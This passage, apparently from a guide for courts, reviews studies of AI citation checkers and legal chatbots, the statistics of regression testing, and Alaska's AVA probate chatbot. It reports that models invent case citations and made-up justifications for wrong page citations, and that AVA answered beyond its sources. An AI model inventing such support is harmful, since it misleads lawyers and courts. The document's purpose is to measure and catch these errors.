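In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which summarizes their earlier results, Liu and her colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor pincite score to missing data. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often lack them. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found the right Supreme Court opinion and both quotations, but could not confirm the pincite because the copy it found had no page markers.

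Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 19.9% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, but GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pincites.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed the data problem by giving models the cited page. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, then replaced some with a different case or a different page of the same case. The models had to decide whether the page supported the statement. He tested 14 setups, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

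| What Verma changed | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the case with an unrelated one | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced it with another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Changed only the page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models were good at recognising the wrong topic but much worse at recognising the wrong page. One citation correctly pointed to page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino, which supports the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and justified it with a sentence that does not appear on that page. It invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. These explanations would mislead a lawyer who read nothing else, so the court should show the reviewer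 the page itself.

Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught most of them. This is another reason to have a program check quotations before a model reviews the citation.

Verma also tried telling the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. Recall on wrong pages in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but false alarms rose too. The share of valid citations that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged rose from 12% to 36%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose only from 4% to 5%, but the model still caught only about half of the wrong pages.

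Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, while GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught 48.5% and raised more false alarms. A checker can therefore get worse when its model changes, so a court should retest it after every change.

Some of the citations Verma labelled as errors may be correct, since the new page can support the statement by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time. Such mislabelling would explain only part of a miss rate of 40% or more.

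### Whether the case supports the claim

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested only step 7. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. It includes the full text of each decision, so a model does not need to look anything up. The claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

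The decision supports a quarter of the claims. Half contradict it, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. The decision neither supports nor contradicts the remaining quarter, some of which add a plausible detail it doesn't mention, such as the length of a prison sentence. A language model wrote all the claims, using real ones from briefs as a guide.

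Seven models sorted the claims into these three groups with an accuracy of between 81% and 97%. Across all seven, they wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. The worst model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7%. (Demir and Canbaz had also used Gemini 3 Flash to extract their example claims, which may have given it an advantage.)

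These results are much better than Verma's on wrong pages, but PARCEL's task is easier because support for a claim can come from anywhere in the decision instead of from one page. Some of its labels are also debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites the section of New York's traffic law at issue but doesn't describe it, so PARCEL labels the claim as not appearing in the decision. A lawyer who looked up the section might reasonably accept the claim.

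The most useful result for a court may be that the models rarely all got the same claim wrong. At least three of the seven were wrong on 290 of the claims, but all seven were wrong on the same claim only eight times. A second checker built on a different company's model should therefore catch some of the errors that the first misses. A lawyer could then concentrate on the citations where the two disagree and spot-check the rest.

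A court testing a citation checker should plant both kinds of false claim and score them separately, as with the yes and no answers about unemployment law.

### Models without a database

LegalCiteBench, the May 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier, shows why a citation checker needs access to a database. Chen built 23,646 questions from 1,000 US court opinions and had 21 models answer from memory.

| Task | Related step | Scores out of 100 |
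|---|---|---|
| List the cases that a court relied on | None; this tests producing citations | 0.1–6.8 |
| Complete a partial list of those cases | None; this tests producing citations | 0.8–6.4 |
| Find and correct a wrong volume, page or reporter | Step 2, without a database | 41–76 |
| Identify a case from its facts | None | 35–74 |
| Decide whether a cited case is the right one, and correct it if not | Step 7, without the opinion | 67–96 |

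The models checked citations better than they produced them, but none was nearly as reliable as a lookup on step 2. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, had the best score, 76.

The scores on the last task are hard to interpret. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 despite being the best at producing citations, so the task probably doesn't mainly measure legal knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers. The grading on the first two tasks also counts a relevant case as wrong if the original court didn't cite it.

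Chen tested three models with an added instruction to admit uncertainty about exact citations, and the results were mixed. Among the answers that scored poorly, the share that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. None of the models became better at giving correct citations.

These models had no retrieval, so their scores are weak evidence of how a working research tool performs, but better evidence of what happens when retrieval fails. If an update breaks the connection to the database and the tool answers anyway, its citations come from the model's memory. A suite can test for this by disconnecting the database in a test copy and checking that the tool reports the problem instead of citing cases.

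### Why "not found" needs its own verdict

The 390 LePhantomCite test excerpts contain 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as hallucinated (65.9%), GPT-5 flagged 33 (25.0%) and Claude Code flagged 14.

Many of these citations use numbers that Westlaw or Lexis assigns to decisions not published in a printed reporter. CourtListener may have the decision but not the number. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished order from a federal court in South Carolina. The lookup failed, but GPT-5 searched the web and found another court document citing the same order. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided, which is much better than calling them fake.

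About 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs the researchers first collected were missing from CourtListener. A checker that treated every missing case as fabricated would wrongly flag about one in ten citations in briefs like these.

How much a failed lookup proves depends on the database. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a recent case that is missing from it is much more suspicious. (CanLII did not allow automated access by AI agents when the Princeton researchers wrote their summary.)

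CourtListener's lookup service returns a different code for each of five outcomes, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A suite could treat them as follows:

| Lookup result | Example | What the suite should do |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 576 U.S. 644 | Go on to check the name |
| No match | 1 U.S. 200 | Record "not found" and search another database |
| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | Record a failure, unless a lawyer recognises the reporter |
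| Several matches | 1 H. 150, which could be in Ohio or Hawaii reports | Use the name, court and year to choose |
| Not looked up | The 251st citation in one request | Record "not checked" and send it again |

A "not found" result should count as neither a pass nor a failure until someone confirms whether the cited case exists. If it counted as a failure, an update that led a research tool to cite more unpublished decisions would appear to make it invent more cases. The database also grows, so a citation missing in March may be there in June. The court should look up the citations from both versions of the tool on the same day and record the date.

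### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. A decent research tool should make far fewer errors, so most of a checker's alarms could be false, as with the software that looks for overruled cases. Suppose a tool's answers contain 1,000 citations, of which 2% are bad, and the checker has 84% recall, like GPT-5, and wrongly flags 10% of the good citations.

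| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Good citations | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 115 alarms (about 15%) are real. The 10% false-alarm rate is not pessimistic, because Verma's models wrongly flagged 4% to 52% of valid citations, depending on the model and the type of document.

Counting alarms is therefore a poor way to compare two versions of a tool. Suppose an update increases the number of bad citations from 20 to 30. The checker would now raise about 25 true alarms and 97 false ones, for a total of 122 instead of 115. The tool makes 50% more errors, but the checker raises only seven more alarms, and the number of false alarms could easily vary by more than that by chance. A lawyer has to read the flagged citations and count the real errors.

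If both versions cite the same page of the same case for the same statement, the lawyer needs to check it only once, and an error there can't be a regression. Programs can settle most questions about names, courts, years and quotations with few false alarms, so the model has fewer chances to raise them. The court should also have someone read a random sample of the citations that the checker did not flag. Only three of the 885 unflagged citations in the example are bad, so a small sample will probably miss them, but it would reveal a checker that has stopped working.

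### Free tools for courts

CourtListener covers most of step 2 for free. It has more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts (Whiston, 2026, *Full CourtListener Data Access via API Now Included with Membership*). Free Law Project (2024) launched the automated lookup with nearly ten million citations, and that number has nearly doubled since. There are more citations than decisions because many decisions appear in more than one reporter. The lookup extracts the citations from a block of text and returns the matching cases, with names that a program can compare for step 3. The public web page checks only one citation at a time.

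Each request can contain up to 64,000 characters, or about 50 pages. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and 60 per minute, which is enough for a regression suite. If a court runs 200 test items on two versions of a tool and each answer has four citations, looking up all 1,600 citations would take about 27 minutes.

The service does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id." and "supra", which refer back to an earlier citation. Free Law Project suggests using Eyecite for those. Eyecite, the free program the service uses to extract citations, can identify them but cannot confirm that they are right. To check a statute, the court still needs the state or federal code itself.

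A court should check the service's terms before relying on it. Since May 2026, new users have had a lower default limit than the old 5,000 requests per hour. Whiston says membership access is for personal, educational, research, journalistic and exploratory use. A court that plans to run checks regularly may need a separate agreement.

For step 8, Free Law Project's *Legal Citation APIs* let a program search CourtListener's citation network. The network shows which later decisions cite a case but not whether they followed or rejected it, so a court still needs a commercial citator, or a lawyer to read those decisions.

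A newer free tool is meant to handle more of the procedure. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) introduces Mellea-LRC, an open-source program that extracts case citations, checks that they are authentic and then checks whether they support the text. It can process a document in about eight minutes. It uses IBM software that makes a language model try again until its output meets rules written in ordinary code. The software also works with small models that run on a laptop, which could appeal to a court that does not want to send draft orders to an AI company. The developers tested Mellea-LRC on 26 court filings that all contained false citations, so the test can't show how it performs on filings without them. Georgia Tech gives no figures for recall or false alarms.

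A court could measure a checker's recall and false-alarm rates for the kinds of case it handles. It could take 100 correct citations from its own past orders, plant errors in half of them using the Princeton researchers' methods, and run the checker on all 100. It could repeat the test whenever the checker changes.

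## Eight ChatGPT versions on the same drafting tasks: telling change from chance

Newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes invent more cases than older ones. In the same paper as their citation-checking experiment, Liu and colleagues gave eight versions the same 92 drafting tasks and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

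Each of the eight versions was at some point the default model for free ChatGPT users. A user who kept asking for the same kind of document would have moved from one version to the next without choosing to.

The researchers started from real court filings that contained fabricated citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. It includes her reasons, such as that the money in her joint bank account goes to household expenses.

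### What the fabrication rate leaves out

The researchers counted a citation as fabricated only if it matched no real case or paired one case's name with another's reference. The other errors described in the previous section, such as wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented holdings, would not count. The rates are therefore a lower bound on citation errors, and a broader definition could change how the versions rank.

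The rates also understate how much the checking work has grown, because newer versions put more citations in each document and somebody has to look up every citation, good or bad. Eight versions and 92 prompts make 736 documents, assuming each version wrote one document per prompt, so the average document had about 11 citations. At that average, a rate of 1.23% means about one fabricated citation for every seven documents, and a rate of 6.57% means about seven for every ten.

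The cited cases have become less famous too. Later courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, while for one GPT-4o version the median was 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case at once, but has to look up an obscure one, and free databases are more likely to lack it. (Less famous cases may also fit the facts better, so this is not purely a fault.)

Liu and colleagues do not mention giving the drafting models a legal database, so the citations presumably came from what the models learned in training. The rates therefore do not apply to RAG tools.

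A court that saw a similar rise in its own tool's results would first need to know how much those results vary when nothing has changed.

### Legal answers that change on repetition

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions to three models, 20 times each, asking which side should win a legal dispute. Each question came from a federal appeals case in which the judges had split two to one. Another model, OpenAI's o1, summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, and changed the names to make it harder for the three models to recall the real outcome.

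The researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one.

| Model | Questions with at least one different answer in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

They also tested o1 itself on 50 of the questions, and its answer changed on 14. Its temperature is fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

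Two runs of the same question would disagree less often than the table suggests. If a model picks the same side 19 times out of 20, the question counts as unstable, but any two runs have about a 10% chance of disagreeing. With a 14–6 split, the chance is 42%.

Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models. A list of unstable questions made with one model is therefore a poor guide to which questions will be unstable in the next, and an update can make a stable question unstable.

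A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found that they weighed the arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis. In one case about commercial speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not. Questions like these have no gold answer, so a changed answer is not a regression. They were also chosen to be hard, and the models agreed with the actual outcome only about half the time, so answers to settled questions should vary less.

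Those models date from 2024, but later ones also vary. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions about contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a different answer in 5 to 7 of 90 comparisons when the researchers changed the amount or order of the output they asked for, and in 6 to 9 of 90 when they repeated an identical request. Without the repeats, they could have attributed the differences to the changed requests, when the cause was probably ordinary variation.

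Longer outputs leave more room for differences. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V3 twice with identical settings to extract the main legal issues from 50 Italian tax judgments, along with the authorities behind each issue. The first run found 78 issues and the second found 83, with 63 in common. On those 63, the runs had an agreement score of 73% for the authorities, compared with 97% for two human experts. The researchers made this comparison before applying their filter for fabricated references, so the finished system should be more consistent.

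### Why identical settings can give different answers

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

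A language model does many additions to score each possible next word. To save time, providers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order of the additions, which can change how the results are rounded. When two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

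Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of this. The AI company asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were the same. The rewritten software ran slower in a separate speed test, where the faster of two versions took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

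Another cause, besides batching, is that providers save and reuse the results of processing text that several requests share, such as a long set of instructions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which rules out any effect from other users. The outputs repeated exactly when this saving was switched off, but reusing saved results could change them.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that wrongly rely on temperature 0 to give reproducible output. A court may not be able to set the temperature to 0, because some recent OpenAI models do not accept a temperature setting. A legal research tool's search step can also return different documents on different days. The practical solution is to expect some variation and measure it.

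### Comparing two versions on 200 items

Suppose a court runs 200 items once on each version of its tool.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| **Old version fails** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The pass rate fell from 80% to 76%, with 18 new failures and 10 new passes. The other 172 items had the same result with both versions, so they provide no evidence about which version is better.

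If the two versions were equally good, each of the 28 changed items would be as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or fewer heads in 28 tosses is about 9.2%. The tester doubles this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.185. This means equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

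Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with an example in which one method fixes eight items and breaks one. Although only nine items changed, the p-value is about 0.04 because the split is so uneven. With 28 changed items, a court would need at least 20 new failures against 8 new passes for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

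Pairing the items makes the test more sensitive. If the court treated 160 out of 200 and 152 out of 200 as results from independent samples, the p-value would be about 0.33.

A p-value of 0.185 does not show that the update is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about one. If a suite twice as large produced 36 new failures and 20 new passes, the same four-point fall would have a p-value just under 0.05. (The next section looks at the opposite problem, a suite with very few items.)

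The court still has to read all 18 new failures, because the test shows only whether the new version is worse on balance. *One Verdict Is Not Enough (2026)*, on regression tests for another kind of AI model, treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect the result, not as proof of a fault. That seems right here too, since some of the 18 may be serious and permanent and others may disappear on the next run.

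Running the old version twice gives a baseline for how many grades change by chance. If 25 of its 200 grades differ between the two runs, 28 differences between the old and new versions are not unusual. If only five differ, most of the 28 probably have a cause other than chance, even though the overall result remains inconclusive.

The grader can add to the variation. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), researchers had 12 models grade the same answers five times at temperature 0. For the least consistent combination of model and instructions, the grades matched 95.5% of the time. On 200 answers, a grader like that could change about nine grades even if the tool stayed the same. A court that uses a model as its grader should regrade some saved answers to see how often the grades change.

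### How often a single run misleads

The best evidence on single runs comes from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions testing academic knowledge, competition mathematics and instruction following, 50 times each. They called a question reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

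Average scores rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items became reliably worse. The researchers then picked one run per version at random to see what a tester with a single run would have noticed.

| What 50 runs showed | Right to wrong in single runs | Wrong to right | No change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 | 10 | 105 | 202 |
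| Reliably better | 8 | 120 | 127 | 255 |
| Practically the same | 26 | 25 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Unclear | 54 | 66 | 255 | 375 |

Only half (87) of the 175 apparent new failures were on items that had become reliably worse. Single runs also missed more than half of the 202 items that had become reliably worse. If the court's suite had the same error rates, about nine of its 18 new failures would be lasting regressions, and it would have missed about 12 other lasting regressions.

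A suite of settled legal questions would probably do better than this, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and only six of their knowledge questions were about law. But the missed regressions are a good reason to run the most important items several times from the start. If the new version gets a filing deadline wrong in one answer out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of catching the error, five runs have a 67% chance, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

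### Separating unstable items from broken ones

The court can now rerun the 28 changed items, say ten times on each version, which makes 560 answers. A program can grade many of them. The table shows four results the court might get for items that first appeared as new failures.

| Item | Old version passes | New version passes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The update broke it |
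| B | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The update made it unstable |
| C | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | It was unstable already |
| D | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | The first failure was rare or a grading error |

Items A and B are regressions. A user who asks about item B will see only one answer, which has an even chance of being wrong. Item C is not a regression but is still a problem if the question matters. The original answer to item D needs checking, because a failure that occurs once in 20 runs would often not show up in ten more.

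With ten runs, the court can detect only large changes. On a standard test for small samples, a drop from ten passes to five has a p-value of about 0.03, and a drop from ten to six about 0.09. The court should leave the first run out of these counts. It chose the items because the new version did poorly on them in that run, so including it would make the update look worse than it is.

A model can start to fail completely on items it previously got right every time. In their study of toxic comments, Ma and colleagues ran the same input 20 times with some randomness switched on and found that 63.8% of the regressions were on comments where the model's answers did not vary at all.

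A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, one model gave the same answer on every run for 24 of 30 contract questions, but three of those answers were wrong. Another did so for 25 questions, with four wrong. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers reworded questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words, but those answers did not match people's judgments well. Repeated runs therefore have to be graded against the gold answer, because comparing them only with each other would reward consistent mistakes.

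Running 200 items ten times produces 2,000 grades but still covers only 200 legal questions, so for the overall comparison, the court should calculate each item's pass rate for each version and treat each item as one observation.

### Citations from the same document

The same problem affects citation counts. Suppose the old and new versions of a tool each draft 20 documents, with 10 citations per document. The old version fabricates 3 citations and the new one fabricates 13. A test that treats every citation as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, which looks like good evidence of a regression.

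But suppose that ten of the 13 fabricated citations are in one document, on an obscure point for which the tool found no cases and kept inventing them. The other 19 documents contain three, the same number as before. The difference then comes from one document and might not appear in a second run.

A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If each document has *m* citations and the correlation between errors in the same document is *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 11 citations and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 4, so 1,000 citations are worth only about 250 independent ones. (The 0.3 is an assumption.)

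The simplest solution is for the court to record whether each document contains any fabricated citation and use the paired test on the results. If it wants to keep the citation counts, it can use a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. It should redraw whole documents instead of single citations.

This problem probably does not explain the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues used a bootstrap and report a p-value of 0.001. With roughly 1,000 citations per version, the gap between 1.23% and 6.57% is about six standard errors if the citations are independent, and about three if they carry only as much information as 250 independent ones. The researchers compared GPT-5.1 with the best earlier version, whose result may have been partly luck. Eight versions can be paired in 28 ways, but even multiplying the p-value by 28, a cautious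 correction for that many possible comparisons, gives 0.028.

The 92 tasks may also overlap. The two example prompts in the paper's appendix ask for the same kind of objection on behalf of the same plaintiff, with different facts. This possible overlap is another reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution.

### Updates that nobody announces

All these tests assume that the tester knows which version produced which answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) warned early, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, that testers might not know this. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest.

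More recent monitoring suggests that unannounced changes continued. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly tests of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each test requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices, which can reveal a change even when the visible answer stays the same. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers they contacted would not discuss the details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

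In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies tell their customers. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering them is the one described in the company's published safety tests.

A court can ask its vendor to use a model name that includes a date and to record that name with every answer. Ma and colleagues recommend tracking prompt versions as well. These steps still can't rule out a silent update, because a company can also change the safety filters or how it routes requests between models, as Abraham and Bucknall point out.

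The court can watch for such changes by choosing a few items that have passed ten times out of ten and rerunning them every week. One failure could be chance. If an item that has passed every week for months fails eight times out of ten, and its gold answer is still correct, something in the tool has almost certainly changed. The court should then run the whole suite, whether or not the vendor has announced an update.

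## The Alaska court chatbot and its 15-question test

The Alaska Court System tests its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), with a core set of about 15 questions. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The court built it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, and the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that gave the first grant. AVA went live in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

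The partners had planned a three-month project, but in January 2026 Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center, said it had taken "well over a year and three months" (NBC News, *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). The last stage took most of a year. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) had already described AVA as being in its final testing phase in February 2025.

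### Errors found in testing

AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. Court staff turned the legal information on the court's website into pairs of questions and answers. AVA is supposed to answer only from those pairs, but in testing it sometimes went beyond them. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Souza told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model they used.

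That answer contains no legal citation, so a citation checker would have nothing to look up. A better grading rule for a chatbot like this one is to fail any factual claim that the court's pages do not support.

AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a webinar with the developers. Runyon mentions inconsistent answers too. At that stage the team was still comparing an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic.

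Early versions of AVA kept offering condolences. Test users said they were tired of hearing them, so the team took them out. A new model could easily bring the condolences back. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, told NBC News that some models follow rules well while others want to prove they are "the smartest guy in the room". A test suite for a public chatbot should therefore include a few checks on tone.

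Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said AVA needed to be "100% accurate" and that this was very hard to achieve with the technology. People who act on a wrong or incomplete answer could harm themselves, their family or the estate. The court had wanted AVA to do what its human helpline staff do, but Marz said the team had lowered that goal because of the errors. None of these accounts includes an accuracy score for AVA.

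### The two lists of questions

Team members asked AVA each test question, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then made changes, and the team tested again. After several rounds, the team cut the questions to a core set for continued quality control.

The sources disagree about the numbers. Court Leader’s Advantage describes a cut from 91 questions to 15, and NBC News reports 91 and 16. The podcast's website has published both lists. Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), the long version, has 89 numbered questions, and the Court Leader short version has 16. The table sorts them by subject, although a few questions could go in more than one row. (A personal representative is the person who manages the estate.)

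| Subject | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a case and general procedure | 17 | 4 |
| Where to file | 5 | 0 |
| Choosing a personal representative, and their duties | 9 | 1 |
| Wills and heirs | 8 | 3 |
| Disputes | 9 | 2 |
| Houses, vehicles and belongings | 10 | 1 |
| Debts and creditors | 6 | 2 |
| Children and guardians | 4 | 2 |
| Alaska Native stock and land | 5 | 1 |
| Fishing permits and boats | 6 | 0 |
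| Outside AVA's subject | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **89** | **16** |

The most serious loss is the last group, which includes "Can you represent me?", "My sister stole my truck" and "My husband hits me." AVA covers only probate estates, so it should answer the last of these by saying so and telling the person where to get help. If an update made AVA more talkative, it might start giving advice about criminal or family law, and no question on the short list would reveal it. Two or three of these questions would be worth restoring.

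The fishing questions are a good test of whether retrieval still works. Whether an heir can lease out a dead parent's fishing permit, for example, depends on rules that few people outside Alaska ever need. A model that stops using the court's pages and falls back on general knowledge is likely to get such a question wrong.

Only five questions on the short list match the long list word for word. Two others, on how to close a probate case and whether a guardian is paid, have no counterpart there. The court would therefore need new baseline answers for most of the short list before it could compare versions of AVA.

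The long list repeats two questions word for word, and several others are near copies, such as one about selling a dead mother's house and one about selling a dead father's house. Near copies are useful for checking consistency, because AVA should give the same answer to both, but they add little coverage.

Neither list contains the question about legal help that led the chatbot to mention a law school that doesn't exist. The published lists also have no gold answers, as-of dates or grading rules. The court may keep those privately, but another court could not run this test from the lists alone.

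### What 16 correct answers can show

A chatbot that fails 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 16 questions correctly, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. If AVA answers all 16 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 17%. For *n* passes out of *n*, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

A court also needs to know how likely the suite is to detect a bad update. If an update breaks 5% of the answers at random, each test question has a 95% chance of being unaffected, and the chance that all 16 are unaffected is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The suite therefore has a 56% chance of catching at least one broken answer.

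| | 16 questions | 89 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate if all pass | 17% | 3.3% |
| Chance of catching an update that breaks 2% of answers | 28% | 83% |
| Chance of catching an update that breaks 5% | 56% | 99% |
| Chance of catching an update that breaks 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

The disagreement over the numbers hardly matters here. If the chatbot answers every question correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 18% with 15 questions and 3.2% with 91. If a change breaks 5% of its answers, 15 questions have a 54% chance of catching the problem, and 91 have a 99% chance.

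Neither list is long enough to establish accuracy close to Marz's 100%. To show with 95% confidence that AVA fails less than 1% of the time, the court would need 299 correct answers in a row.

These figures also overstate how much the test shows. They are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of what people ask, but the team picked them by hand. LawDroid then improved AVA using its answers to the long list, so AVA probably does better on those questions than on new ones. Questions that LawDroid never saw would give a fairer estimate.

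Updates also may not break answers at random. If an update breaks only the answers about fishing permits, and the short list has no questions about them, the court won't catch the problem however many times it runs the list.

A small suite also provides weak evidence for an overall comparison. On the paired test from the previous section, a 16-question suite would need six new failures and no new passes for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A court with so few questions has to judge each new failure on its merits.

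### The case for a short list

Jeannie Sato, who directs the court system's access to justice services, told NBC News that the long test took too much time to run and evaluate. Her team is small, and its members have other jobs. According to Runyon's second *Chatbots for justice* article (2025), the team began with the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and such a project often takes about 30% of each member's time.

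Sato's team also chose the 16 questions with some care, including questions that AVA had answered wrongly, complicated ones, and basic ones that users are likely to ask often. If an update that breaks 5% of questions overall is twice as likely to break questions like these, it has a 10% chance of breaking each one, and the chance that the test catches it rises from 56% to 81%. An error on a common question also does more damage because more people see it.

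AVA also covers only one type of case in one state and draws on one set of web pages, so 16 questions test a larger share of its subject than they would for a research tool that covers all of American law. Each answer links to the pages it came from, and the Alaska Court System tells users to check them in its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. But many users are grieving and have no lawyer, so it would be unwise to rely on them to check.

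The expense is in the grading, not the running. Martin said that in one setup, 20 questions cost about 11 cents. At that price, putting all 89 questions to an old and a new version would cost about a dollar. If a lawyer needs five minutes to grade each answer, though, the 178 answers would take about 15 hours, compared with less than three hours for the short list. (The five minutes is a guess.)

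Fifteen hours is a lot to spend every month, but it seems reasonable when the court replaces the model, which probably happens a few times a year at most. The court could use the short list for routine checks and the long list, with duplicates removed, when it changes models.

Martin told NBC News that the team would need regular checks and might have to update the prompts or the model as developers release new models and retire old ones. He did not give a schedule or a score that a new model must reach.

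The court's transcripts of users' questions and AVA's answers are a good source of new test items. They would show which subjects come up most often and whether, for example, fishing permits belong on the short list. The court's FAQ also mentions the possibility of an outside audit with a published report.

### Chatbots with published scores

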